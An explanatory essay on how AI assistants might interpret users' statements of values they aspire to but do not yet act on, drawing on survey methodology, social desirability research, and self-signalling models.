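# When Users Tell an AI the Values They Wish They Held

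## What is the difference between holding a value and wishing to hold it?

In an aspirational statement, a speaker describes a value they want to hold or live by but do not yet fully act on. People make such statements to AI assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, when they describe the person they would like to be. For example, Maya, who is learning to code, tells an assistant, "I want to become a real programmer, so make me work things out myself." Three weeks later she writes, "just give me the code." The assistant cannot satisfy both messages. If the first is binding, meaning it still applies when Maya later asks for something that contradicts it, the assistant should hold back the code, or at least hesitate. If not, it should hand the code over.

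A value is a lasting view of what is worth doing or being, and it applies across many situations. A preference ranks particular options, such as a hint over a finished function. Maya holds a value when it already guides her choices even when acting on it is harder, for instance when she spends an evening on a bug that the assistant could have fixed in seconds. Economists and psychologists also separate stated preferences, which are what people say they want, from revealed preferences, which are what their choices suggest they want. Choices need interpreting too, since a request like "just give me the code" could come from a taste for shortcuts or only from a deadline.

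A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. At midnight Maya wants the code, but she may also want to be someone who would rather find the bug. Philosophers dispute whether that second-order desire represents what she really wants any better than her desire for the code does. Her original sentence combines several of these things. The first half reports an aspiration, and the second gives an instruction that the word "so" makes dependent on it.

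### Four readings of Maya's first message

Maya may actually hold the value she stated. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lists the signs survey researchers use to recognise a genuine preference: it stays stable over time, holds up when the question is reworded, predicts what the person chooses, and fits with related attitudes. If Maya's statement shows these signs, her later request needs an explanation specific to that request. Perhaps the code was routine setup that she never meant to learn from.

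Alternatively, she may have been sincere about a value she does not yet act on when doing so means giving something up. The wording offers some support for reading the message as a sincere aspiration, because a person who already worked things out alone would have less reason to ask an assistant to *make* her do it. In that case, a lapse after three weeks is roughly what one should expect, and it is weak evidence of whether she meant what she wrote.

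Maya's statement may instead be self-presentation. Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that others, or oneself, will view favourably. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two forms of it: impression management, in which the speaker deliberately shades an answer for an audience, and self-deception, in which the speaker believes the flattering answer. Maya might also be signalling identity, using the statement to show herself or others what kind of person she is. Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that people feel the same pressure to impress a machine as they do to impress a person. But self-deception needs no audience, and for a while a self-deceived Maya would look much like a sincere one to an observer.

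Finally, Maya may have had no settled view. The program asked about her goals, and she typed something reasonable. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish between non-attitudes and constructed preferences. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but wants to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant. They cite Converse's 1964 study of public opinion, in which people who answered the same political questions months apart gave nearly random replies on several issues. A constructed preference is assembled on the spot from whatever considerations are salient. It gives some information about what the person cares about, though it may not last when the context changes. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) presents construction more hopefully, as reflection that turns latent values into concrete preferences in new contexts. If that is right, Maya may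 have begun to form the value by writing it down.

The readings lead to different expectations about what she does next.

| Reading | An ordinary evening, nobody checking | Work due in an hour | Asked again a month later, in other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held value | Tries first and asks for hints | May take the code, then goes back to understand it | Gives the same answer |
| Sincere aspiration | Tries on some evenings, gives up on others | Takes the code | Gives the same answer, with regret about the lapses |
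| Self-presentation | Takes the code | Takes the code | Gives the same answer if the same people, or her own self-image, are at stake |
| No settled view | Does whatever is easiest | Takes the code | Gives an answer that depends on the wording |

Holding a value and wishing to hold it look almost the same in the deadline column, so a single request for finished code, which is all the assistant has so far, is weak evidence against the earlier statement. The assistant would learn much more from what Maya does on ordinary evenings.

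### Actual, ideal and ought selves

In *Self-Discrepancy*, Higgins (1987) distinguishes three pictures of a person: the actual self, which is the attributes someone believes the person has; the ideal self, the attributes someone hopes the person will have; and the ought self, the attributes someone thinks the person has a duty to have. That someone can be the person or a significant other, such as a parent or spouse, so each picture has two versions. Higgins calls the ideal and ought versions self-guides, and proposes that people are motivated to bring their view of themselves into line with the guides that matter to them. Not everyone has all four guides, and some people may have only ought guides.

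Maya's sentence, "I want to become a real programmer", could express any of the self-guides. She may hope to be a real programmer, or her mother may hope it for her. She may think that anyone who ships code has a duty to understand it, or she may only know that her manager thinks so. An assistant that reads only the sentence cannot tell a wish from an obligation that Maya has absorbed from someone else.

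The difference between an ideal and an ought affects how a reminder would feel. Higgins argues that falling short of an ideal is the absence of something good and goes with disappointment and sadness, while falling short of an ought is the presence of something bad and goes with fear and restlessness. He reports correlational and experimental support for this pairing. If an assistant quoted Maya's first message back to her, she might feel a little deflated if the message expressed an ideal, or anxious if it expressed an ought.

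Higgins also holds that the effect of a gap depends on its accessibility, or how readily it comes to mind, and that recent context can change this. People presumably think of their ideals when answering a question about their goals on a settings page, but not when a program is failing at midnight. This alone could explain why one person writes two such different messages. However, the theory is mainly about how gaps feel, so an assistant can't use it to estimate how often people close them.

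### What an assistant could aim at

Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that "alignment with user preferences" can mean three things. An assistant could match the user's stated preferences, the revealed preferences that best explain the user's behaviour, or what they call deep preferences, those that would best satisfy the user's deeper values and commitments.

Maya's case shows that the labels alone do little to settle what an assistant should do. She has stated two preferences, so an assistant that goes by what she says still has to choose between the earlier and the later one. An assistant that goes by what she does will give her the code if her behavior over the past three weeks resembles her last message. An assistant that goes by her deeper commitments first has to decide which of the four readings is true.

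Clatterbuck and colleagues see merit in each target. Users may not want an assistant to copy their conduct if it could do better, which favours "do as I say, not as I do". But people can be wrong about their own preferences, which favours watching what they choose. Deep preferences might be the ideal target, but they are the hardest to elicit, and Clatterbuck and colleagues set them aside. They argue that where deep preferences differ from users' words or conduct, developers should impose constraints that do not come from the user's input. This is a large step because it moves the decision from Maya to a company.

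People's words can also be a worse guide to their choices than their past behavior because they write instructions badly. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people choose between the lotteries in 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, predicted 71% of a participant's later choices from the written instructions, and another predicted 74% from the participant's 13 past choices. Two past choices were enough to match the written instructions. Instructions that an AI wrote for the same task did about as well as the choice data, so the information can be put into words, but participants had difficulty doing so.

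Few people have an ideal self at stake when they choose between lotteries. A mismatch between what people say and what they do therefore does not prove that they are stating values they wish they held, and some of it will come from difficulty putting preferences into words. Ellis and Huang also found that when instructions and past choices pointed to different predictions, Claude followed the instructions more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did. Models already favor one or the other, whether or not anyone intended it.

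The deep target needs a sharper definition before anyone could build towards it, because it tends to blur what a person would want if rational and informed with what is objectively best for that person. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024), a review of over 400 papers, separates the two. A well-informed Maya might still want to program even if another career would suit her better. The review also notes a drawback of aiming at informed wants, which is that researchers have to correct the preferences they observe, and the correction does not come from the data.

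*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a test called reflective endorsement. Let $\tau$ be the course that events take and $\theta_T$ the person's preferences at the end of it. The score $D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T)$ measures how dissatisfied the person is with that course when looking back. It is high if, in hindsight, the person would prefer some readily available revision of that course. The test allows dissatisfaction up to a tolerance, $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$. If Maya wishes a year from now that the assistant had made her struggle more, the score is high.

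The problem with relying on Maya's hindsight is that the assistant helps shape it. If the assistant has written all her code, she may no longer care about programming and may approve of the whole year. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, expect assistants that people consult about life goals to influence "who we want to be and to become". People looking back would then judge the assistants by aspirations the assistants had influenced.

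### Where such statements enter an AI system

Value specification is the task of telling an AI system which values to act on. Ideals can slip into it at several points, most obviously in the conversation, where Maya's sentence works as an instruction for as long as it remains in the assistant's context.

Stored settings and memory make the user's statement last longer. A user can write it into custom instructions, which OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes as direct guidance about what ChatGPT should know and how it should respond. ChatGPT can also remember it without being asked. According to OpenAI's June 2026 post *Dreaming*, the first version of memory relied on strong cues such as the word "remember", but a background process now draws on many past conversations and keeps a summary up to date. The difference could matter to Maya, because custom instructions hold her own words,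 while a summary that changes with her chats might come to describe someone who wants finished code after she has asked for it twenty times.

OpenAI sorts the preferences that memory should follow into instructions about how to respond, personal preferences or constraints such as "I'm vegetarian", and implicit preferences, such as an interest in local options based on where the user lives. "I want to be vegetarian" doesn't clearly fit any of these categories, although a user who says it should be treated differently from one who orders a steak. The problem is plausible. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* quotes a statement in which OpenAI conceded that saved memories could contradict one another, and half of its example was "I'm training for a marathon".

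The ideals of annotators, the people who rate or compare AI answers, can also affect models that everyone else uses. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1,396 people who first said how much seven qualities of AI answers mattered to them and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. Participants who prioritised a quality favoured models that other people perceived as strong on it, but not the particular answers that scored higher on text measures of that quality. Concrete requests predicted ratings better. People who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, and people who asked for longer ones gave it more. By the same logic, Maya's "make me work things out myself" may be a better guide to what she will reward than "real programmer", though Chen and colleagues showed this pattern only for length.

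Companies also ask the public directly. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of a series of prompts and explained their rankings. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting changes to its written rules for model behaviour. The company acknowledges that participants judged each behaviour separately, without weighing one principle against another. People who hold a value keep to it even when they have to give up something else they want, so a consultation of this kind has trouble telling held values from wished-for ones.

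Annotators' ratings shape an AI assistant through preference-based training, which developers usually call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the standard procedure, as Ghafouri and colleagues describe it, annotators compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a reward model to predict those judgements, and adjust the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The procedure assumes that annotators have preferences about the answers, that the task captures them, and that pooling many judgements recovers the signal when annotators disagree. It uses only the judgement, so the choice of an annotator who prefers the answer they think they ought to prefer counts the same as that of one who would choose it outside the task.

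A constitution is a written statement of values and rules that a company uses to train or direct a model. Anthropic uses the word for its Claude models, and OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec, which *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. According to *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic draws on the text at various stages of training, and Claude uses it to write example conversations and rank possible responses, which can become training data for later versions. A constitution can also tell a model how to treat users' aims. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Claude to attend to both a user's "immediate desires" and their "final goals", and Maya's two messages could easily be one of each.

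## How much do people shade their answers to look good?

Survey researchers have worried since George Gallup's first national poll in 1936 that people shade their answers to look good, and they can sometimes check those answers against records. In the first American National Election Study, in 1952, 74% of respondents said they had voted, but official turnout was 63%. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) also cites a review in which 30 to 70% of clinically confirmed drug users underreported their drug use.

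An assistant can't check Maya's first message against a record, because no record shows who really wants to be a programmer. Researchers who study attitudes and values have the same problem. Some use questionnaires meant to identify people who tend to give answers that make them look good. Others change how they ask, so that nobody can trace an embarrassing answer to the person who gave it.

### Shading for others and shading for oneself

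The psychologist Delroy Paulhus did much to develop the distinction between impression management and self-deception, which he tested in *Two-component models of socially desirable responding* (1984). He gave undergraduates several existing desirability questionnaires and used factor analysis to find which measures rose and fall together. The measures formed two main clusters, best described as self-deception and impression management. He then compared scores from people who answered anonymously with scores from people who answered in public. Public scores were higher by the largest margin on the questionnaires most closely tied to impression management, as one would expect if people were adjusting those answers for an audience.

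Paulhus recommended that researchers correct personality questionnaires for impression management but not for self-deception. This makes sense if the aim is to learn how people see themselves, because self-deceived people believe what they report. It is less useful for an assistant trying to work out what Maya will want on a weeknight, because her sincere view of herself may be wrong.

The two components can also be linked to opposite kinds of answers. In *Socially Desirable Responding and Sexuality Self-Reports* (1998), Meston, Heiman and colleagues gave 504 people anonymous questionnaires about their sex lives. People who scored high on self-deception reported better sexual adjustment. People who scored high on impression management reported less sexual experience, lower drive and fewer unrestricted fantasies. Since the answers were anonymous, these people had little to gain by impressing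 anyone. Some may have shaded their answers out of habit, but others may have led more conventional lives, in which case their impression management scores partly reflected how they really behaved.

### Can a questionnaire detect flattering answers?

Crowne and Marlowe (1960) introduced the best-known desirability scale in *A New Scale of Social Desirability Independent of Psychopathology*. They looked for behaviour that people approve of but seldom manage, and turned it into 33 true-or-false statements, such as "I have never intensely disliked anyone". Each flattering answer earns a point. A group of 120 students averaged just under 14 points. Crowne (1983) later explained in *This Week's Citation Classic* that people who endorse such statements are claiming some very improbable things about themselves, and that he and Marlowe took high scores as an indirect sign of a need for approval.

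One of the 33 statements is "I always try to practice what I preach". Answering "true" adds a point, but someone who sincerely aspires to do this could truthfully give that answer, because the statement mentions only trying. So this item, at least, can't be used to distinguish people who are sincerely trying from people who just want to look good.

Paulhus's questionnaire, the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding, has people rate 40 statements on a seven-point scale and scores the two components separately. UBC Sauder's *Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding (BIDR)* gives "I am a completely rational person" as a sample item for self-deception and "Once in a while I laugh at a dirty joke" for impression management, where the flattering answer is to disagree.

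Neither questionnaire reliably separates people who really are that good from people who only claim to be. Someone who never gossips gives the same answers as someone who lies about gossiping. Psychologists call this the dispute between style and substance, because a high score could reflect a habit of giving flattering answers (style) or admirable traits the person actually has (substance).

Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott (2021), in *Are social desirability scales desirable?*, compared scores on these scales with people's behavior rather than with their answers to other questionnaires. They pooled 41 samples, totaling 8,980 people, who had completed both a desirability scale and an economic game. In the dictator game, for instance, one player decides how much of a sum of money to share with another, so being generous costs the player money. They reasoned that higher scores should go with less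 generous play if high scorers exaggerate their virtues, and with more generous play if they have the virtues they claim.

The correlation was 0.04, so the scores account for less than 0.2% of the variation in generosity. The results for the two components, available for only six samples, were similar: 0.07 for impression management and 0.03 for self-deception. The correlation was slightly higher with imaginary money (0.07) than with real money (0.02). This hints at posing, since being generous with imaginary money costs nothing. But the correlation was not negative even with real money, and it did not differ significantly between online and laboratory games.

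Lanz and colleagues conclude that the scales measure a blend of style and substance, and that researchers should stop using them. Their reasoning has a gap, because a scale that measured only exaggeration would also be unrelated to generosity if people who exaggerate are as generous as anyone else. A better test would measure the exaggeration itself, and Lanz and colleagues describe one study that came close. Müller and Moshagen (2019) had the same people play with imaginary money and with real money. The difference between the two was larger for people with high impression-management scores, as expected if the scales measure style, but those people also cheated less on a separate task, which fits the view that the scales measure substance.

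Either way, a high score does not show whether someone's conduct falls short of their words, so an assistant that gave Maya one of these questionnaires would have no good reason to discount what she said. Paulhus Lab's *Socially Desirable Responding* acknowledges that the confusion of style with content remains unsolved, and reports that the group has turned to the overclaiming technique. Researchers ask people how familiar they are with a list of things, some of them made up, so any familiarity people claim with the made-up items must be exaggerated.

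### Hiding the answer in a coin toss

The other approach is to try to make it safe for people to answer honestly, rather than to identify those who exaggerate. In the randomized response technique, chance determines whether a person answers truthfully, and only that person sees the outcome.

Suppose a survey asks programmers whether they have ever handed in code they didn't understand. Each programmer tosses a coin in private. On heads they say "yes" whatever the truth is, and on tails they answer honestly. Let $\pi$ be the share who have really done it and $\lambda$ the share who say "yes". Half the group says "yes" because of the coin, and a share $\pi$ of the other half says "yes" because it is true:

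$$\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\pi, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi = 2\lambda - 1.$$

If 600 out of 1,000 programmers say "yes", then $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\pi = 0.2$, so about 20% have handed in code they didn't understand. More generally, if the device calls for an honest answer with probability $p$, the estimate is $\pi = (\lambda - (1-p))/p$.

The method protects people because a single "yes" proves little. In this example, about 200 of the 600 people who said "yes" have done it, so anyone who learned that one person said "yes" and assumed guilt would be wrong two times out of three. The method also makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 people, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) rises from about 1.3 percentage points for a direct question answered honestly to about 3.1.

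Lanz and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the technique reduced flattering answers, but warn that it can confuse people or make them suspicious. The formula also assumes that everyone follows the coin's instructions. An innocent programmer may refuse to say "yes" on heads, and each refusal lowers the estimate.

The bogus pipeline pressures people to answer truthfully. Before asking their questions, researchers convince participants that a device such as a lie detector will expose false answers. Lanz and colleagues consider this deception at odds with the American Psychological Association's ethics code.

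### Hiding the answer in a list

The list experiment replaces the coin with a count. Blair and colleagues illustrate it with a survey that Kramon (2016) reported on, carried out in Kenya after the 2007 election. Interviewers read one randomly chosen group of people a list of four ordinary campaign experiences, such as seeing a politician's posters nearby, and asked how many had happened to them, without asking which. Another group heard the same four and a fifth: receiving money from a party or politician. Because chance decided who heard which list, any difference between the groups' average counts should come from the fifth item:

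$$\hat{\pi}^{*} = \bar{Y}_{\text{five items}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{four items}}.$$

In Blair and colleagues' data, the 622 people who heard four items reported 1,076 experiences in total, an average of 1.730 each. The 653 people who heard five reported 1,263, an average of 1.934. The difference is 0.204, so about 20% of people had received money.

A third group heard a different fifth item, about voting for someone *because* of the money. Those 569 people reported 1,118 experiences, an average of 1.965, which implies that the money swayed the votes of about 23%. The true share can't be higher than the share who received money, which was estimated at 20%, but each estimate has a standard error of about five points, so a three-point difference is well within chance.

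When interviewers asked directly, about as many people admitted receiving money as the list experiment had suggested, but clearly fewer admitted that the money had influenced their vote. Kenyans were apparently willing to report what had happened to them, but much less willing to report an unflattering reason for their own choice.

The method assumes that people count the sensitive item truthfully and that adding it doesn't change how they count the others. Even when both assumptions hold, the estimates are very noisy, because only half the sample hears the sensitive item and the other items add variation to their counts. Blair and colleagues calculate that with 2,000 people, under typical conditions, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points for a direct question and 4.1 for a list experiment. A list experiment would need about 28,000 people to match the precision of 2,000 direct answers.

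A slightly biased direct question can therefore come closer to the truth than an unbiased list. According to the corrected figures in *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, researchers surveying 1,000 people should use a list only if they expect a distortion of more than 5.6 points. For a survey of 2,000, the threshold is 3.9 points.

### What thirty years of list experiments found

Blair and colleagues tried to collect every list experiment from the first, in 1984, to the end of 2017. They found 264 where they could compare the list with a direct question and where the original researchers had expected people to shade their answers in a particular direction. The table gives the direct answer minus the list estimate, in percentage points, so a positive number means more people said "yes" when asked outright.

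| Subject | Expected distortion | Average difference (95% interval) | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling one's vote | Underreporting | −8 (−13 to −4) | 19 |
| Voting | Overreporting | +7 (−1 to +14) | 10 |
| Racial prejudice | Underreporting | +4 (−2 to +9) | 9 |
| Religious prejudice | Underreporting | −1 (−7 to +4) | 12 |
| Prejudice about sexual orientation | Underreporting | −1 (−8 to +6) | 16 |
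| Attitudes about sexual orientation | Overreporting | −2 (−19 to +14) | 5 |
| Authoritarian regimes | Underreporting | −8 (−16 to 0) | 13 |
| Authoritarian regimes | Overreporting | +14 (+7 to +21) | 21 |
| All experiments | Underreporting | −4 (−5 to −2) | 196 |
| All experiments | Overreporting | +12 (+8 to +15) | 68 |

Blair and colleagues report that the distortions are typically smaller than 10 points, and close to zero on some subjects. They were surprised that people seemed to report their prejudices honestly. The largest distortion is in support for authoritarian regimes, where the wrong answer could lead to prison, so fear probably explains more of it than vanity does.

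The low average of 4 points comes mostly from other kinds of questions, so it may not fit aspirational statements. People who describe their ideals are more likely to overclaim a virtue than to hide a vice, and the average for overreporting is 12 points, three times the figure for underreporting. Almost a third of the overreporting experiments were about authoritarian regimes, so 12 points is probably too high for a question about reading more or learning to code.

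Averages can also hide errors that cancel out. Blair and colleagues note that some people hide racist views while others flaunt them, depending on the company they keep. If one group understates a view and another overstates it, the average may look accurate while many individual answers are wrong. And because the method is so noisy, Blair and colleagues cautiously conclude that they can rule out average distortions of 10 or 15 points on most subjects, not that people are frank.

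The most important limit for Maya's case is that a list hides her answer from the interviewer but not from herself. If she likes to think of herself as someone who works things out alone, she will count that item on a list just as she would claim it in an interview. List experiments therefore measure shading for other people and mostly miss self-deception. Blair and colleagues attribute most of the known overreporting of voting to memory errors, since list experiments recover so little of it. But a list would also miss overreporting by people who see themselves as voters, so self-deception may help explain the figures too.

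### Are value questionnaires contaminated?

Most of these experiments concern behaviour or opinions about other groups. Value questionnaires instead ask people how important things such as honesty, success or tradition are as guides in their lives. Each item is something many people admire, so rating it as important is an obvious way to look good.

Fisher and Katz (2000), in *Social-Desirability Bias and the Validity of Self-Reported Values*, treat such shading as a threat to the validity of values questionnaires, because a person who rates honesty as supremely important may be reporting what their culture admires more than what guides them. Schwartz, Verkasalo and colleagues (1997) were less worried. In *Value Priorities and Social Desirability: Much Substance, Some Style*, they attribute the links between people's values and their desirability scores mostly to real differences between people.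 Someone who prizes conformity, for example, has a reason to behave in approved ways, so they could score high on the Marlowe–Crowne social desirability scale by answering truthfully.

The results from economic games weaken any argument that relies on correlations between desirability scales and people's values. If the scales pick up both posing and character, such a correlation can't prove whether the values people report are genuine or shaded to look good. The correlations also tend to be small in at least one neighbouring field. Across 29 papers on the environment, desirability scores correlated on average only 0.06 to 0.11 with the attitudes, intentions and behaviour that people reported, though the results varied a good deal between studies.

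How researchers ask about values probably matters more than whether they correct the answers afterwards. Maya can say that every admirable value is important to her. But if she's asked whether understanding her code matters more to her than finishing on time, she has to choose, which is more like the decisions she faces at work. People can still put the most respectable value first, but it's harder for them to make themselves look good on every value.

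Measuring bias in statements of value poses a deeper problem. Blair and colleagues define bias as the difference between the share of people who say "yes" and the share for whom "yes" is true, and they acknowledge that this makes sense only if each person has a true answer. A Kenyan voter asked about receiving money has one, but a person with no settled view about craftsmanship has no true answer to shade. Someone who wants to care about craftsmanship more than they do could honestly give two different answers, depending on how they read the question. A researcher who compared the higher answer with that person's conduct would find a gap and might wrongly attribute it to vanity.

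### Are people franker with machines?

Blair and colleagues offer a theory of when people shade their answers, which can help us judge whether they do so with AI. In this theory, a person gives a biased answer only if four things are true. They have someone in mind as they answer, who may be themselves. They think that person can find out or guess what they said. They think that person prefers a particular answer. And they expect a bad consequence, such as embarrassment or punishment, if they give a different one. Using a computer can remove the interviewer, but people may still have themselves or others in mind as they answer.

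The survey evidence mostly supports the idea that people answer more honestly without an interviewer. Lanz and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Gnambs and Kaspar (2015), which found that people were more inclined to report sensitive behaviour on a computer than on paper, even though a paper form has no interviewer either. Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008), in *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, randomly assigned university graduates to a human telephone interviewer, an automated telephone system or a web form, asked about matters such as their academic record, and checked the answers against the university's files. Graduates reported more unflattering facts, and reported them more accurately, on the web than to a human interviewer, with the automated telephone system in between.

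Blair and colleagues point out that self-administration, unlike coins and lists, can reduce bias without adding noise. Other researchers have achieved something similar by playing recorded questions through headphones or putting a screen between the interviewer and the respondent. Blair and colleagues could not use their own collection to test whether people shaded their answers less online, because researchers had tended to use different survey methods for different subjects.

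Unlike a web form, an AI assistant holds a conversation. In *It's Only a Computer*, Lucas, Gratch and colleagues (2014) tested whether people answer differently when they believe they are talking to a computer. Participants had a health-screening interview with an on-screen character, which some believed was run by a computer and others believed was controlled by a person. Those who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of disclosing things and less impression management, and observers judged them more willing to open up. The character looked the same in both cases, so the difference came from whether participants believed a person was controlling it.

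This result supports Clatterbuck and colleagues' doubt that people feel much pressure to impress a machine. But it also suggests that the effect depends on what users believe about their audience, and those beliefs could vary a lot. On a private account, Maya may think that nobody else will read her message. On an account that her employer pays for, she may suspect that her manager can see it, and managers like to read sentences such as "I want to become a real programmer." People who know that their answers will help train an AI may have another reason to adjust them.

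Stating ideals also differs from answering the questions in most of these studies. Answering honestly about drug use or failed exams means admitting something embarrassing, which is easier to do to a machine. Maya's first message contained nothing embarrassing, so she had little to gain from privacy. Privacy may matter more for her second message, because many people would find it easier to type "just give me the code" to a program than to say it to a teacher. If so, users may give an assistant more honest accounts of their lapses than they would give a human tutor, but state much the same ideals to both.

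## Why do people describe an ideal self when nobody is judging them?

Privacy makes people more honest about their failings, but it does less to stop them exaggerating their virtues. In the study by Kreuter and colleagues, replacing the interviewer with a web form made no similar difference to what graduates said about sources of pride, such as academic honours and donations to the university. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Survey Self-Reports* (Brenner and DeLamater, 2016) argues that hiding a bad act and overclaiming a good one have different causes. In Higgins's terms, people hide bad acts mainly because of the ought self, and overclaim good ones mainly because of the ideal self, often without meaning to deceive.

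They argue that when researchers ask people what they do, people answer with who they are. A student who reads "how many days did you work out last week?" takes it partly as a question about whether she is an active person. If being active matters to her, she wants to say yes. Going to the gym takes an hour and perhaps a membership fee, while answering a survey takes a few seconds, so the survey is an easy way to be the person she would like to be.

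### Gym visits and text messages

Exercise is a good subject for testing this idea because gyms keep records. In February 2014, when it was too cold for much outdoor exercise, Brenner and DeLamater sent undergraduates at a large Midwestern university a web survey about daily life. They hid two questions about exercise among others about libraries and campus events. The students then texted the researchers for five days whenever they started a new activity. Afterwards, 285 of them let the researchers see when they had scanned their ID cards at the campus gyms.

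On the survey, students said they had used the gyms on an average of 1.74 of the past seven days. Card scans for the same week showed 1.08 days, so students had overstated their visits by about 60% with no interviewer present. Their reports by text message were much more accurate. Over the five days of texting, they reported 0.92 gym days and the scans showed 0.85. For exercise anywhere, students reported 2.78 days out of seven on the survey but only 1.14 out of five by text, or about 1.6 per week.

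The texts worked like a time diary, in which people list whatever they do in order. Nobody asks a diarist about exercise, so she can report a lecture, lunch and an evening in the library without considering whether she is a fit person. Forgetting could also explain part of the gap, because people write diaries at the time rather than from memory, but a week is a short time to remember, and forgetting alone should lead some people to report too few visits. In an earlier experiment, Brenner and DeLamater (*Social Desirability Bias in Self-reports of Physical Activity*, 2014) randomly assigned people to a web survey or to texting, and again found more overreporting on the web.

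The 2016 survey also asked students to rate how important exercise was to them, from 0 to 10. Students who falsely claimed a gym visit rated exercise as more important than students who admitted not going did, and about as important as students who accurately reported their visits did. This suggests that overreporters care about exercise as much as people who do it, but get to the gym less often. However, the ratings came from the same survey as the false claims, and students who exaggerated one answer may have exaggerated the other.

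Brenner and DeLamater also told half the texters that the study focused on physical fitness. This made no significant difference overall, but it seems to have changed what some students did. Among those who rated exercise as not at all important, the predicted chance of exercising rose from almost zero to nearly 25%. The researchers had expected the effect in students who valued exercise most, so this result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

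### How many Americans go to church?

Researchers have checked claims about churchgoing in several ways, including headcounts. In 1993, Kirk Hadaway, Penny Long Marler and Mark Chaves used attendance counts from Protestant churches in one Ohio county and Catholic churches in 18 dioceses. Polls suggested that 40% of Protestants attended in a given week, but the counts suggested 20%, according to Hadaway and Marler's *Did You Really Go To Church This Week* on Religion Online.

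Some of that gap may come from who answers polls. In the Los Angeles Times' *Researchers Challenge Data on Churchgoing*, a researcher named Woodberry argues that polls include too many regular churchgoers because they are easier to reach at home and more willing to talk. Woodberry put the national rate of churchgoing at about 29%, while Hadaway put it at no more than 21 or 22%.

*Exceptional behavior or exceptional identity* (Brenner, 2011) compared church attendance as reported in ordinary surveys with attendance recorded in time diaries, across 14 countries and four decades. The American gap was 10 to 18 percentage points, according to the blog post *New study on American church attendance* (Legally Sociable, 2010). In Ireland, where attendance is also high, the gap was only about four to eight points, according to the news report *Americans exaggerate reports of church attendance, U-M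 study reveals*. Poor memory alone should produce more similar gaps. In the same news report, Brenner suggests that Americans hear the survey question as "Am I the type of person who would attend church?"

A 2005 national survey in Canada provides a better check on Woodberry's objection. It included both the usual question and a time diary (Brenner, 2012, *Identity as a Determinant of the Overreporting of Church Attendance in Canada*). The same people answered both, so a sample with too many churchgoers can't explain why the two measures disagree.

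Phone data shows the largest relative gap. Pope (2024), in *Religious Worship Attendance in America*, used location data from about two million smartphones and estimated that 5% of Americans attend services weekly, compared with about 22% who say they do. Weekly attendance is a stricter standard than the headcounts used, since someone who goes once a month is counted that Sunday but isn't a weekly attender. Some people also leave their phones at home, as Pope acknowledges in *Response from Devin Pope, on religious attendance* (2024), and someone who goes every other week may loosely call that "weekly". But few of the people who overstate their attendance never go at all, since 73% of Americans entered a place of worship on its main day of worship at least once in the year.

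An audience may still make some difference. Christian Today's *Americans exaggerate church attendance, new study says* describes research in which 30% of people said by phone that they seldom or never attended services, compared with 43% online. But when the Pew Research Center randomly assigned people to a phone interview or a web survey, it found little difference in reported attendance, according to Brenner and DeLamater. Either result is consistent with the identity account, which requires only that people still overclaim when they answer alone, as the students did about the gym.

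### What is the point of signalling to yourself?

It seems odd that anyone would gain by telling themselves something flattering, since they should already know whether it is true. The economists Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec offered an answer in *Self-Signaling and Diagnostic Utility in Everyday Decision Making* (2003). They assume that people don't fully know their own dispositions and learn about them partly by observing what they do. An act then has two kinds of value, which a simplified version of their model adds together:

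$$U(a) = u(a,\theta) + w\,E[v(\theta)\mid a].$$

Here $a$ is the act and $\theta$ is the person's true disposition. The first term is the act's ordinary net benefit. The second is how good the person feels about what the act suggests they are like, and $w$ is how much they care about that.

Suppose Maya values being certain that she is a real programmer at 10 points and being certain that she isn't at 0. She currently thinks the chances are even, which she values at 5. Typing "I want to become a real programmer" takes her almost no effort. If everyone in her position would type it, she learns nothing new by typing it and stays at 5. But if she would take her own refusal as a sign that she doesn't care, refusing would drop her to 0, so she types it.

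Now suppose the act is spending an evening on a bug. Someone who cares about the craft loses 4 points by doing this, and someone who doesn't loses 12. The first person gains 10 points in return, so they spend the evening on it. The second would gain at most 10, so they ask for the code instead. People learn more about themselves from the harder act because fewer people do it. If everyone lost more than 10 points by doing it, nobody would.

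In this example, Maya recognises that her words are easy to say and so are weak evidence of what she is like. Bodner and Prelec also consider people who take their acts at face value, overlooking that they acted partly to feel good about themselves. If Maya were like this, she would go from 5 points to 10 just by typing the sentence. Typing it is worthwhile either way, but the Maya who recognises how easy it is only avoids thinking worse of herself, while the one who takes it at face value thinks better of herself without having earned it.

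*Identity, Morals, and Taboos* (2011), by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, adds the role of memory. In its model, people have some sense of their motives when they act but may later lose access to it and have to infer their values from what they did. Someone who is unsure of their values therefore has a reason to create evidence for their future self. A message saved in an assistant's memory could serve as such evidence, and writing one takes very little effort.

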